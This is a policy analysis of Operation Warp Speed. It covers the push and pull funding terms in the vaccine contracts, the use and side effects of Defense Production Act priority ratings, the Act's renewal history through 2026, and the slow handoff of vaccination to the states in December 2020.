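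If the buyer covers 85 percent of each firm's costs in advance, it spends $4.25 billion. The weakest firm then risks only $150 million of its own money, so a payment of $1.5 billion on success is enough to bring it in. With 1.5 successes expected, the pull payments cost $2.25 billion, bringing the total to $6.5 billion.

That is $1.5 billion more than pure push, but the mixture keeps out firms with no real prospects, which would accept a grant that covers all their costs. Suppose ten more firms join the example, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and the buyer cannot tell them from the original five. Pure push now pays for fifteen firms and costs $15 billion, as much as pure pull. Under the mixture, each of the ten would have to spend $150 million of its own money for a 1 percent chance at $1.5 billion, which is worth $15 million. They stay out, and the cost remains $6.5 billion.

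Athey and colleagues work through a more realistic version, in which companies build enough capacity for each of the five best-chosen candidates to supply 250 million people within three months, at a cost of $10 billion per candidate. Pure push costs $50 billion. The 85/15 mixture costs $53.2 billion, including a bonus of $33 for each course that a successful company delivers early. Keeping some of the companies' own money at stake therefore adds about 6 percent to the cost.

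Besides attracting firms with poor prospects, push funding gives a company that recovers all its costs little reason to economise or to stop a failing project, and may tempt it to charge unrelated overheads to the government. The buyer also has to know whom to fund, so it can miss a good candidate from a company it has never heard of. Operation Warp Speed was less exposed than most buyers to these problems, because its officials had screened the field themselves and were in daily contact with the companies.

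Pull funding is expensive, and it does little to speed up delivery unless the contract rewards it. A deadline alone may not help much. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union. The Union sued, asking for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge loosened the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total. Penalties large enough to match the harm of a delay would bankrupt a supplier or deter it from signing, since a company cannot control how quickly trial volunteers catch a disease. Pull funding also requires the company to cover its own costs until it delivers, which Pfizer could do but a small firm like Moderna might not have been able to.

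For these reasons Ahuja and colleagues advise buyers to pay most of the cost of factories directly, and to write contracts for capacity rather than for doses. A company with a contract for doses may fill it slowly from the plant it already has. Their advice fits vaccine factories because the cost of a factory is fairly easy to check and the leading candidates were clear by the summer of 2020. Ahuja and colleagues think pull funding works better when the hard part is the research, because a buyer then cannot judge the costs or the best approach as easily, and pull attracts only firms that believe they will succeed. In later theoretical work, Sayed and Snyder derive a condition under which pure pull costs less than pure push.

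### The six production agreements

The government used both methods, and the mix varied by company. The terms below cover each company's first 100 million doses and come from GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

| Company and date | Value | Per dose | When the government paid | If the government ended the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
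| Pfizer, July 2020 | $1.95 billion | $19.50 | On delivery, and only after authorization or a licence | No-cost settlement, expected within 30 days of notice |
| Moderna, August 2020 | $1.2 billion | $12.25, plus $3.00 if authorized by 31 January 2021 | At milestones, without waiting for authorization | Could end it if authorization failed, or for convenience; stop-work period cut from the usual 90 days to 30 |
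| Janssen, August 2020 | $1 billion | about $10 | At milestones, as above | Full payment for finished doses, partial payment for unfinished ones |
| AstraZeneca, October 2020 | $1.2 billion | about $12 | At milestones, as above | Payment for the share of work done and reasonable closing costs; some milestones in full if the government left by choice |
| Novavax, July 2020 | $1.6 billion | about $16 | At milestones, as above | Negotiated payment for work done |
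| Sanofi, July 2020 | $1.8 billion | about $18 | At milestones, as above | Negotiated payment for work done |

For the last four companies, the price per dose is the agreement's value divided by 100 million doses, and some of that money may have paid for other work. The six agreements total $8.75 billion. GAO put all awards for the first 600 million doses, from March to November 2020, at $12.8 billion, so roughly $4 billion went to development and other work outside these agreements.

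The prices are hard to compare because the companies took different risks. Pfizer charged more than Moderna, but it had paid for its own research and would have received nothing if its vaccine had failed. In April 2020, HHS had awarded Moderna $430 million for trials and other development work. Counting that award and the $3 bonus, each of the first 100 million Moderna doses cost the government about $19.55, slightly more than a Pfizer dose. If Moderna's vaccine had failed, the government would have lost much of the money. Janssen's vaccine was by far the cheapest per person protected, because it needed one dose and the others needed two.

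Moderna's bonus is the clearest example of a payment for speed. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 18 December 2020, 44 days before the deadline, and the company became eligible for an extra $300 million. The bonus was crude because Moderna would have earned the same amount for an authorization on 30 January. It also depended on the date of the FDA's decision, which Moderna only partly controlled, rather than on finished doses, which were scarce that winter. Athey and colleagues would have attached the bonus to each course delivered early. The bonus may have encouraged Moderna to prepare its application quickly, but the pandemic and Pfizer's slight lead gave it plenty of other reasons to hurry.

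The termination terms limited what the government could lose. If a vaccine failed, officials could stop the work and pay for what the company had already done, without buying all 100 million doses. DOD officials told GAO that the terms let them rely more on some companies and less on others as the evidence came in. The programme still paid for failures. The first production agreements for the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines were worth $3 billion in total, but the FDA never authorized either vaccine, and the country turned out not to need them.

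### Officials in the plants and rights to the recipe

The five companies that took money in advance also accepted some supervision. They let HHS and DOD officials into their factories to watch production and spot problems early, and DOD generally obtained technical data such as batch records and quality results. The officials told GAO that funding development gave them insight into each company's progress that they did not have with Pfizer. Pfizer's representatives said that its agreement had no "person in plant" provision because the company had taken no government funding under it.

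DOD also wanted protection in case a company abandoned its vaccine. The companies had developed their vaccine technology before the programme began, in some cases with government help, and officials concluded that the government did not own the essential patents. DOD therefore wrote a new kind of clause. If a company decided to stop making or selling its vaccine, or filed for bankruptcy, it would have to license the formula and the know-how so that another manufacturer could make the vaccine for sale only to the government. Five companies agreed. DOD could not get the clause from Pfizer because, officials said, the government had played no part in developing the company's vaccine.

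Pfizer's agreement also excluded march-in rights, which let the government require a company to license an invention that public money helped to produce. These rights would probably have been of little use with the other five companies, because officials knew of no invention likely to come from the programme's funding.

The licensing clause covered a narrow set of events. It did not apply if a company had quality or production problems but kept trying. The government could not use it to bring in a second manufacturer just because it wanted more doses, or to respond to a steep price rise in a later contract. These situations were more likely than a company abandoning its vaccine, since a company with a working vaccine and a guaranteed buyer had little reason to stop.

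Even where the clause applied, it might not have helped quickly, because a new manufacturer would have needed suitable plants, experienced staff and training in the process from the original company. DOD officials acknowledged that buying more from another company might have been quicker.

Officials relied on other protections against price rises and shortages. Moderna's contract fixed the price of later orders by giving the government options on another 400 million doses at $16.50 each. Officials also expected that having several vaccines on the market would keep any one company from charging too much. That was reasonable if several vaccines succeeded, but from December 2020 until late February 2021 only Pfizer and Moderna had authorization, and with Pfizer the government had neither officials in the plants nor a right to license the vaccine. A licence would not have helped if a company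 could not get enough materials to meet its schedule. In that case, officials said they could use the Defense Production Act to move the company's orders ahead of other customers'.

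## Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that the government could get military goods quickly out of a civilian economy. The Act had seven parts, called titles. Four of them gave the President power to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and real estate loans, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let those four expire in 1953. Three remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report for members of Congress:

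- Title I lets the President require companies to accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets the President pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies.
- Title VII holds the definitions, the expiry date and some further powers, such as making voluntary agreements with industry.

Operation Warp Speed relied mainly on Title I of the Defense Production Act, through priority ratings. A priority rating on a contract obliges suppliers to fill it ahead of unrated orders when they cannot fill all of them on time. A vaccine contract qualifies for a rating because "national defense" in the Act includes preparing for emergencies.

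### How a rating works

The President has the power to rate contracts and has delegated it by executive order to several department heads. HHS has it for medical supplies, and the Commerce Department has it for most industrial goods. Commerce in turn lets DOD rate its own contracts. A company can rate the orders it places only if it is filling a rated contract itself.

The detailed rules are in a Commerce regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and HHS has a similar set for medical supplies. Orders are rated either DO or DX. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of unrated work. DX is for programmes of the highest national priority, so most rated orders are DO. Every rated order must give a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not meet this requirement.

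A supplier that receives a rated order normally has to accept it, on its usual terms and at its usual prices. It may refuse if, for example, the customer will not meet those terms or the supplier does not sell the item. It may not refuse because it has already promised its output to customers with unrated orders. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after delaying those orders, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, with much shorter limits in some emergencies.

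The supplier must then schedule production to meet the rated date, but it needs to disrupt other customers' orders only as much as that date requires. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A filter maker with a rated order places rated orders for the plastic and membrane it needs, and its plastics supplier does the same for resin. One rating on a vaccine contract can therefore reach a chemical plant that has never dealt with the government. Companies need not apply the rating to small purchases if the goods will arrive on time without it.

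Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance, and few suppliers would want to be prosecuted for holding up a vaccine in a pandemic. The Act also protects suppliers that comply. If a supplier delivers late to an unrated customer because it had to fill a rated order, that customer cannot recover damages for the delay.

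### Who waits for the filters

Suppose a company can make 100 filters a week and has promised 80 to ordinary drug makers. A vaccine company then sends it a rated order for 60, due this week. The filter company uses its 20 spare filters first and has to take the other 40 from the 80 it promised, so the drug makers get half of what they were promised.

How long they wait depends on the delivery date and on whether the order repeats.

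| Rated order | What the vaccine company gets | What the drug makers get |
|---|---|---|
| 60 once, due in three weeks | 20 a week for three weeks | All 80 every week |
| 60 once, due this week | 60 this week | 40 this week, with the missing 40 spread over the next two weeks |
| 60 every week | 60 a week | 40 a week, falling 40 further behind each week |
| 60 every week for each of two vaccine companies | 100 a week between them, 20 fewer than they ordered | Nothing |

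If a factory can make at most 100 filters a week, a priority rating can put its idle capacity to work, but so could an ordinary order. Once the factory is running at full capacity, every filter the rated customer gains is one that another customer loses, so the rating shifts the shortage to other customers without reducing it.

The rules also do not rank the unrated customers, and the company can divide the remaining 40 filters among them without government approval. It may split them evenly, or serve its largest customer in full and send nothing to a small firm that makes the only treatment for a rare disease.

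When both vaccine companies' orders have the same rating, the filter maker must first fill the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates match, the one that arrived first. It must turn down any delivery date for the second company that would delay the first company's order. Ratings therefore help a government most when it gives them to only a few orders.

### What the programme rated

DOD and HHS officials told GAO that by December 2020 they had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. By the spring of 2021 all six vaccines had ratings, even Pfizer's. GAO found that federal agencies had used the Act, and other measures with similar aims, more than 100 times across the whole pandemic response by September 2021.

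Staff at one plant making COVID-19 vaccines said they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had typically shipped within one week before the pandemic. They blamed worldwide demand for shortages of disposable reactor bags, reagents and certain chemicals. Ratings gave another company priority for bags, filters and lipids, the fats that surround messenger RNA.

By March 2021 most of the six companies told GAO that supply problems were not holding up production, and those using ratings generally said the ratings had helped to keep materials coming. This is fairly good evidence that the ratings worked for the companies that had them, but it doesn't show how much they mattered, because officials were also taking several other steps. BARDA's experts had drawn up a list of critical supplies that all six vaccines needed, and customs officers were speeding equipment through the ports. The vaccine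 companies also got priority for supplies, so they were the least likely to notice any harm the ratings caused.

The six rated vaccines drew on many of the same suppliers, so somebody still had to decide which vaccine got scarce materials first. The Continuity Book, DOD's internal handbook for the programme, warned that using the Act requires close coordination of priorities and deliveries to keep production stable. One vaccine company told GAO that suppliers had complained the Act could disrupt production by limiting their flexibility and their ability to make full use of their plants. This is plausible, since a factory that interrupts a long run for an urgent order loses time changing over. In that case a rating would reduce total output as well as redirect it.

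A rating also could not replace goods that nobody was making. Early in 2021 a fire at an American plant delayed deliveries of one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks. After an explosion at a foreign plant, the producer had to move production of the same material to another country. Officials expected the vaccine companies to manage with the supplies they already had. GAO warned against relying on a few sources, mostly abroad, where an American rating generally has no legal force.

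### Adding capacity

The other way to deal with a shortage is to make more. If the government pays the filter maker to install a second line that makes another 60 units a week, the vaccine company gets its 60 and the drug makers keep their 80. But a new line may take months to build and get through inspection, while a rating can change next week's deliveries. The two tools work best in sequence, with ratings managing the shortage until the new capacity opens.

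By early 2021 the Army Corps of Engineers, which also worked on the vaccine plants, was overseeing seven Operation Warp Speed agreements to expand capacity, including support for makers of cell culture media and glass vials. Officials were also helping the contract manufacturer Catalent add a line for fill-finish work, the step in which a plant puts bulk vaccine into sterile vials or syringes. Catalent did this work for Moderna and Janssen.

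These projects resemble those Title III is meant to fund, but agencies did not always use it. GAO counted some expansion projects for medical supplies separately because agencies had carried them out under other powers. Much of the Title III money also came late. Congress gave the Act's programmes $1 billion through the CARES Act in March 2020 and another $10 billion through the American Rescue Plan in March 2021, when vaccination was already under way.

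In an essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Schadlow quotes Eric Chewning, a former defence official who oversaw work related to the Act, asking whether the government was really expanding capacity under it or "reshuffling the deck chairs". Schadlow adds that there have been few assessments despite billions in spending. Officials can count the new production lines at a single plant, but it is harder to tell whether a whole industry's capacity has grown, because a subsidised factory may hire its engineers from another one.

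### The medicines that waited

The Continuity Book, written by people who had used the ratings, called the Act "not a miracle solution". The country had little fill-finish capacity even before the pandemic, and the book acknowledged that using that capacity for COVID-19 left less for other life-saving medicines. For future emergencies, it advised building enough capacity for both the surge and ordinary business.

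Other officials in the partnership told GAO in early 2021 that ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other life-saving treatments, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, which also had a rating, warned of the same effect. It also thought companies might stockpile supplies they did not need, fearing that the government would rate those supplies next. If the drug makers in the filter example each order a few extra weeks' supply, the queue gets longer even though no patient needs more medicine.

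HHS replied that the Act was not the main cause of the shortages, which it attributed to manufacturers around the world trying to produce vaccine for more than 7 billion people with existing plants. The department was probably right that worldwide demand made fill-finish lines scarce, but that does not answer the complaint, because the ratings then determined which patients had to wait.

Some of those patients had thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that can push the eyes forward, cause double vision and, in severe cases, threaten sight. In January 2020 the FDA had approved the first drug for the disease, Tepezza, which is given as eight infusions three weeks apart. Its maker, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on Catalent to fill the vials. On 17 December 2020, three days after public vaccinations began, Horizon announced that Tepezza would run short. It said the government had ordered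 Catalent to give priority to COVID-19 vaccines, and that Catalent had cancelled Horizon's production slots for that month.

Supply did not resume until April 2021, partly because the FDA had approved a process in March that let Horizon produce more vials per run. The explanation for the interruption comes from Horizon itself, but it is consistent with Catalent's work for Moderna and Janssen and with what the programme's officials said about fill-finish capacity.

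None of this proves that the ratings were a mistake. Thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day that winter, and a delay of a few months in treating a rarely fatal disease may well have been worth accepting. But the process was weak, because the officials who rated the vaccine contracts did not have to identify the medicines that would lose their places, and the manufacturers who cancelled the slots had no duty to compare the patients' needs. An official with a list of the drugs filled on Catalent's lines could perhaps have protected the few drugs that had no substitute while giving up little vaccine.

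### Vaccine makers abroad

A foreign vaccine company that buys American filters is in the same position as the drug makers in the example. Its orders have no American rating, so they wait behind rated orders even when the government has not banned exports.

The Serum Institute of India, which makes more vaccine doses than any other company, was producing AstraZeneca's vaccine and preparing to produce Novavax's. In March 2021 its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, complained that American rules were holding back bags and filters. On 16 April he publicly asked President Biden to lift the "embargo" on exports of raw materials. American officials denied there was one. They were legally correct, since the ratings did not forbid exports, but a supplier whose whole output goes to rated customers has nothing left to send abroad.

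The size of the effect is harder to establish. HHS's point about worldwide demand applies here too, and the Serum Institute would have struggled to get supplies in the spring of 2021 under any American policy. The best evidence that the ratings mattered is the government's response. In late April the White House redirected to India an American order of supplies for making the AstraZeneca vaccine, which it said would be enough for more than 20 million doses. On 3 June it removed the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, so that their American suppliers could decide which orders to fill first.

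At that point the FDA had not authorized any of the three. For months the ratings had reserved materials for vaccines that Americans could not yet get, while the Serum Institute was making one of them for people who could get it. Reserving the materials made sense in 2020, when nobody knew which candidates would succeed. By the spring of 2021 the country expected enough doses from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen for every adult, so the case for keeping the ratings for the other three was much weaker.

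### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. In 2018 Congress renewed the Act until 30 September 2025, so it was in force throughout Operation Warp Speed.

Most of the government's powers under the Act lapsed in 2025 while Congress was still debating its scope and possible reforms, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived the Act that November and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, was longer and included the whole of the Gulf War. The four sections that never expire include the protection for companies that break other contracts to fill rated orders, but not the power to issue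 ratings.

In December 2025 the annual defence bill moved the Act's expiry date to 30 September 2026. The latest extension, a single sentence in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), lasts only until 11 December 2026. The law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, and took effect when the President signed it in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). It also bars DOD from using its stopgap money to start producing new items or to raise production rates. During the ten-week extension, DOD can still move its orders up a supplier's queue but has less freedom to pay for more output.

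Another short extension looks likely. Government funding runs out on the same day as the Act, and Congress is discussing a further stopgap into February or March 2027 (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Congress could extend the Act in that bill, as it did in the last one, but the extension would not be automatic.

A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is before the House. It would keep the Defense Production Act in force until 30 September 2031. It would also raise the limit on unspent money in the Defense Production Act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion, which should make it easier to pay for new capacity. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026, but it had no companion in the Senate by mid-August.

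The bill would narrow Title I as well. At present the President can order ratings whenever they seem "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The bill would first require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The 2020 vaccine ratings would have met this requirement because two such declarations were already in force. An AI emergency might begin with no declaration in force, though the President could sign one.

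## The handoff to the states in December 2020

Priority ratings gave Operation Warp Speed legal power over the companies that made its filters and vials, but it had no comparable power over the nurses and pharmacists who would give the injections. In December 2020 it therefore reached a handoff, the point where responsibility for a task passes to a body the command cannot direct.

GAO divides a vaccination campaign into four steps, and authority changed hands partway through them.

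| Step | What it involves | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritization | Choosing who goes first | Governors, after advice from the CDC |
| Allocation | Dividing scarce doses | The programme among the 64 jurisdictions, by adult population; each jurisdiction among its own providers |
| Distribution | Shipping doses to vaccination sites | The programme and the CDC, through McKesson, Pfizer and the parcel carriers |
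| Administration | Giving injections and recording them | Hospitals, pharmacies and clinics, mostly under the jurisdictions' plans |

Operation Warp Speed handed off to the states partway through allocation. It told each state how many doses it could have, and the state chose the delivery addresses and how many doses to send to each.

Federal leaders were inconsistent about who was responsible for giving the vaccinations. *Officials Optimistic About COVID-19 Vaccines in Near Future*, from the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), reports that in November 2020 HHS Secretary Alex Azar listed administration among four tasks needed to get vaccine to Americans and called the effort a partnership with the jurisdictions. By February General Perna was telling senators that administration lay outside the programme's mission. A governor who had listened to Azar could reasonably have expected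 more help with clinics than Perna's officers thought they had to provide.

### Twenty million people by New Year

On 2 December Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, said it could distribute 40 million doses that month, enough to immunize 20 million people (Rev, *HHS Briefing on Operation Warp Speed, Vaccine Distribution Transcript December 2*, 2020). He expected enough for another 30 million people in January and 50 million in February. These were forecasts of supply, but by early January critics were treating the December figure as a commitment to vaccinate 20 million Americans (Young, 2021).

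The figure was already a reduction from the 55 million doses that the Pfizer and Moderna contracts had projected by the end of the year. Pfizer's share was 40 million. In late summer the company told officials it would have 50 million, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021), an NPR investigation. In mid-November it told them it would fall short of 40 million. Its estimate fell to 22 million in early December and then to 18 million, and Pfizer released 16 million by the end of the year.

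Azar's deputy chief of staff, Paul Mango, accused Pfizer of concealing the truth. A company spokesperson replied that officials had known fewer doses were coming and had planned in November for 22.5 million from Pfizer. The contract made such disputes hard to settle because it described the delivery dates as estimates and gave the government no express right to check the reasons for a delay.

The states were working from different figures, the planning allocations of 6.4 million Pfizer doses and 12.5 million Moderna doses that Perna had sent them in late November. He intended to ship half at once and hold the rest for second shots, due three weeks later for Pfizer and four for Moderna. The states received the figures through Tiberius, a software platform the programme had built to combine data on supply, shipping and vaccination. Before the FDA had authorized either vaccine, they used it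 to enter "micro plans" listing each delivery address and quantity. With these plans in place, deliveries of each vaccine began within 24 hours of its authorization.

### The allocation error

In the first week the programme shipped 2.9 million Pfizer doses. Within days, administration officials told many states to expect 25 to 40 percent fewer doses in the next shipment than they had planned for, according to Axios' *Governors complain of COVID-19 vaccine cutback* (2020), and some states had their expected doses cut by nearly half.

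The national total for the second week was about 2 million Pfizer doses, 31 percent less than the first week's. GAO found that 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data received a second allocation more than 25 percent below their first. Immunization staff had to decide, at short notice and without an explanation for the cut, which hospitals would get fewer doses than they had scheduled staff for. Governor Jay Inslee of Washington called the change "disruptive and frustrating".

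Officials offered several explanations that week.

- Two of them, speaking anonymously, told reporters that the early numbers were projections and that some states had mistaken them for fixed allocations, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. They added that the programme was now spreading each week's deliveries over several days, which might look like a cut.
- Another official told Axios that Pfizer had committed to fewer doses than it had forecast.
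- Pfizer said on 17 December that it had millions of doses in its warehouse and was waiting for shipping instructions.
- Perna said on 19 December that he had approved forecast sheets showing more doses than were ready for release.
- Slaoui said on 20 December that the government had wrongly assumed Pfizer's doses were ready to ship. An FDA rule required a two-day wait for a certificate of analysis, the quality document for each batch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US cut number of vaccines sent to some states*.

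Slaoui's account is the most convincing because it fits both Pfizer's statement and Perna's. The doses existed, but the programme could not yet allocate them. His account also means the error was in a number that people typed into Tiberius, which better software would have passed on just as quickly.

Perna apologised personally to the governors and told reporters, "I failed. I'm adjusting," according to WHYY's *General sorry for ‘miscommunication’ over vaccine shipments*. People familiar with the matter told NPR that he was taking the blame for the whole team. He then set a weekly schedule, which he described on 21 December. States would learn their allocation on Tuesday, finish their plans by Thursday, place orders, and receive the doses from Monday to Friday of the following week. This gave them less notice than the November forecasts but a more reliable number.

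### The reserve that was not there

The other confusion concerned second shots. If a government holds back half of every batch, it can be sure of having everyone's second dose, but only half as many people can start vaccination. Suppose factories release 8 million doses a week, and the government ships 4 million and stores 4 million. After three weeks it has stored 12 million doses. If it then releases them, 12 million more people can start immediately, but this is a one-time increase, and their second shots have to come from new production.

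On 21 December Azar said that 20 million second doses were "in reserves", in addition to 20 million first doses for that month, according to Rev's *Defense Officials Press Conference on Operation Warp Speed Transcript December 21* (2020). On 12 January he announced that the government was releasing its entire supply and would no longer hold back second doses, so some state officials expected larger shipments. Three days later he said there was no stockpile of second doses.

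The December figure probably included unfinished doses. Pfizer released 16 million doses by the end of the year, so reaching 40 million would have required 24 million from Moderna, whose contract projected about 15 million. Officials may also have started using the held doses in early January, when the first recipients became due for a second shot.

At the same 12 January briefing Azar urged states to vaccinate everyone over 65 and younger people with a documented illness, although the CDC had recommended that people over 75 and frontline workers come next after health workers and care homes. One group representing local health officials told GAO that communities had done little or no planning for the wider eligibility. Azar also said that within two weeks each state's allocation would depend on how many of its doses it had used and how many older residents it had, but in February officials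 said that allocations were still based on adult population.

### Nursing homes, and two states

The programme's arrangement with pharmacy chains to vaccinate people in long-term care, who were the most likely to die of Covid-19, started slowly. On 21 December Perna said that more than 1,300 of the roughly 70,000 sites had begun, and a reporter noted that most states would not start until the following week. By the middle of February, two months into the rollout, the two largest chains, CVS and Walgreens, had held a first round of clinics at over 60,000 sites, according to Perna.

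West Virginia was the only state to turn down the federal pharmacy programme. It used local pharmacies that already served its nursing homes and put the campaign under a task force led by the head of the state's National Guard. By the end of December it had offered first doses in all its long-term care homes, and in January it had one of the highest vaccination rates in the country.

California was among the slowest states that month to use its doses. It passed them to dozens of local health departments and several large hospital systems, which followed different rules on eligibility and booking. In late January it chose the insurer Blue Shield to run a single statewide network.

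The comparison is not entirely fair, because California has more than twenty times West Virginia's population and its hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients. But West Virginia did have something close to its own joint command, whose leaders had authority over the part of the job that the federal programme could not direct.

### Why the first doses moved slowly

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses reported given | Share given |
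|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
| 2 January 2021 | about 13 million | 4.2 million | 32% |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

By 30 December, providers had reported vaccinating 14 percent of the 20 million people for whom Slaoui had promised enough vaccine. That count comes from GAO's *Critical Vaccine Distribution, Supply Chain, Program Integrity, and Other Challenges* (2021). The CDC published the January count, and both include only first shots.

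The early figures undercount the injections clinics had given. A provider had up to 72 hours to report an injection to the state, which had another 24 hours to check the record, and one of GAO's interviewees put the whole delay at four or five days. Late reporting probably explains part of the jump of 1.4 million in three days. Delivery counts also varied. According to Lopez's *Perna*, Perna said in a briefing at the end of December that over 14 million doses had been distributed. In February he told senators that the programme had delivered more than 20 million by the end of 2020. The higher figure may include doses that the companies had handed over but that had not yet been shipped.

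Even so, clinics were clearly using less vaccine than was available. The allocation error cannot explain this, because it removed about 900,000 doses from one week's shipment, while some 9.6 million doses already distributed had no recorded injection on 30 December. The error hurt the governors' trust in the programme more than it slowed vaccination.

Uncertainty about future deliveries was a problem that lasted longer, continuing well after vaccination had sped up. A clinic has to book patients and staff before the vaccine arrives, and rural areas relying on mobile vans need even more notice. *Early Challenges Highlight Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Vaccination Programs* (2023), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, draws on accounts collected from 56 state and city immunization programmes in March 2021. One programme was planning for anything between 3,600 and 50,000 doses. Another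 said that the numbers in Tiberius could change the day before a delivery. These programmes were by then vaccinating far more people than in December, so poor forecasts were probably not the main obstacle.

Money is a stronger candidate. State health and immunization officials had asked Congress for $8.4 billion in the autumn. Before vaccination began, the CDC had made about $340 million available to the jurisdictions, with $200 million announced in September and $140 million due on 15 December, the day after the first public vaccinations. This was roughly a dollar for each American, and slightly less than the $350 million a year that the CDC normally gave the jurisdictions for routine vaccination. The programme's production agreements for the six vaccines came to $8.75 billion.

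Congress provided more money in the spending act of 27 December, and in January HHS announced over $3 billion for the jurisdictions, out of at least $4.29 billion that the CDC intended to give them. Officials and providers told GAO that they had needed money earlier to hire and train staff and prepare their data systems. They were also short of people. New cases averaged about 225,000 a day in early January, and hospitals were supposed to vaccinate their workers while also treating the patients.

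Planning fell short as well. In September 2020 GAO had recommended that HHS, with DOD's support, set a date for a national plan covering both distribution and administration, but in January it found that the departments had still not fully done so. The CDC had published a playbook in September, every jurisdiction had written its own plan, and the programme had rehearsed with the states every week, but these exercises mostly stopped at state level. Some county health departments and hospitals took no part, so they did not know when doses would arrive, and some hospitals did not know whether they were supposed to vaccinate community doctors and nurses who were not on their staff.

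The data systems added work at a bad time. Each jurisdiction had its own immunization register, and the CDC ran a separate national system. Tiberius combined data from hundreds of systems for federal officials, but it did not make those systems compatible. Providers with old record software had to upload vaccination records by hand, and one state told the inspector general that it could not coach 1,200 providers. The CDC had aimed to connect every register to a shared exchange, the IZ Gateway, by 30 September 2020. In March 2021 one programme said it could not look up the individual records it needed even with a connection. This made it hard to find neighbourhoods that the campaign had missed, though it probably prevented few injections.

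Perna answered complaints about the pace by saying it was "dictated and executed by the states". He saw this as a strength because governors knew their populations. The states replied that they had to run the largest vaccination campaign in the country's history with little money, unreliable numbers and an exhausted workforce. Both accounts are largely accurate. But only the federal government could have paid for clinics at the necessary scale, and it had known since the summer that it would need them. Late funding therefore seems the most serious avoidable cause of the slow pace, and Congress and the administration share responsibility for it.

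### What changed in early 2021

The Biden administration took office on 20 January and made a series of changes over the next two months.

- From late January it gave states three weeks' notice of their allocations, instead of one.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reimbursed states for vaccination costs and helped to set up clinics that could give between 250 and 6,000 doses a day. By 26 March there were 6,838 federal staff at 997 federally supported sites.
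- Doses began going directly to retail pharmacies on 11 February and to community health centres later that month.
- In March it allowed dentists, paramedics, veterinarians and medical students, among others, to give the vaccine.

Some of this had begun under the previous leadership. Azar's officials signed up the pharmacies in November, and Congress approved the December funding before the change of government.

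The federal government bypassed the states for some doses by sending them straight to pharmacies and health centres. State and local officials told GAO that these programmes helped higher-risk people get vaccinated (*HHS Agencies’ Planned Reviews of Vaccine Distribution and Communication Efforts*, 2021). At first, though, states had little or no information about the doses these programmes received, so a state could send more vaccine to a town that already had plenty. The CDC told the inspector general that states could see those allocations by May 2022, long after the shortage had ended.

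Supply grew much faster than any of these programmes. The companies released an average of 8 million doses a week between December and mid-February, and 24 million a week from 22 February to 29 March. Many of the later doses were in production before 20 January, because a batch of Pfizer's vaccine initially took 110 days to make. In January the FDA found that a Pfizer vial held six doses instead of five, which increased the supply by up to a fifth wherever clinics had the right syringes. In March the states were still complaining of a shortage of these syringes.

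The share of delivered doses recorded as given rose from 23 percent on 30 December to 82 percent on 27 March. Most of this rise came from the growing total of deliveries rather than better organisation. The delay between delivery and a recorded injection hardly changed, and a steady delay leaves a smaller share of doses unrecorded as a campaign goes on. On 30 December, the 9.6 million unrecorded doses equalled about twelve days of deliveries at the average rate since vaccination began. On 27 March, the 32.8 million unrecorded doses equalled about eleven days of deliveries at that month's rate. The comparison is rough because the December deliveries came in bursts.

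Supply therefore explains most of the increase to 147.8 million doses, but clinics still had to keep up with it. Weekly deliveries roughly quadrupled, and at the pace reported in December, providers would have given fewer than 20 million doses by 27 March. The extra vaccinators came from states, hospitals, pharmacies and FEMA, and no count separates their contributions.

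## Which features made the difference

Clinics could give so many injections by the spring of 2021 because companies had made the vaccine early and in bulk. Several features of Operation Warp Speed might explain that early production, but the programme also had advantages it did not create. Six explanations are common, and several could be true together. Each can be checked because it implies something about other products, companies or countries.

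| Explanation | What we should see if it accounts for most of the result |
|---|---|
| The joint command | Products outside the command, or only loosely tied to it, came later |
| Money spent at risk | Companies and countries with less advance public money had vaccine later, or had less of it |
| Decades of research on messenger RNA and coronaviruses | Products that rested on mature research came first, whoever ran the programme |
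| Capable companies with a large market | Experienced manufacturers beat newcomers |
| A faster regulator | Products that the FDA handled more slowly lagged |
| A virus that is easy to vaccinate against | Many vaccines worked, including foreign ones |

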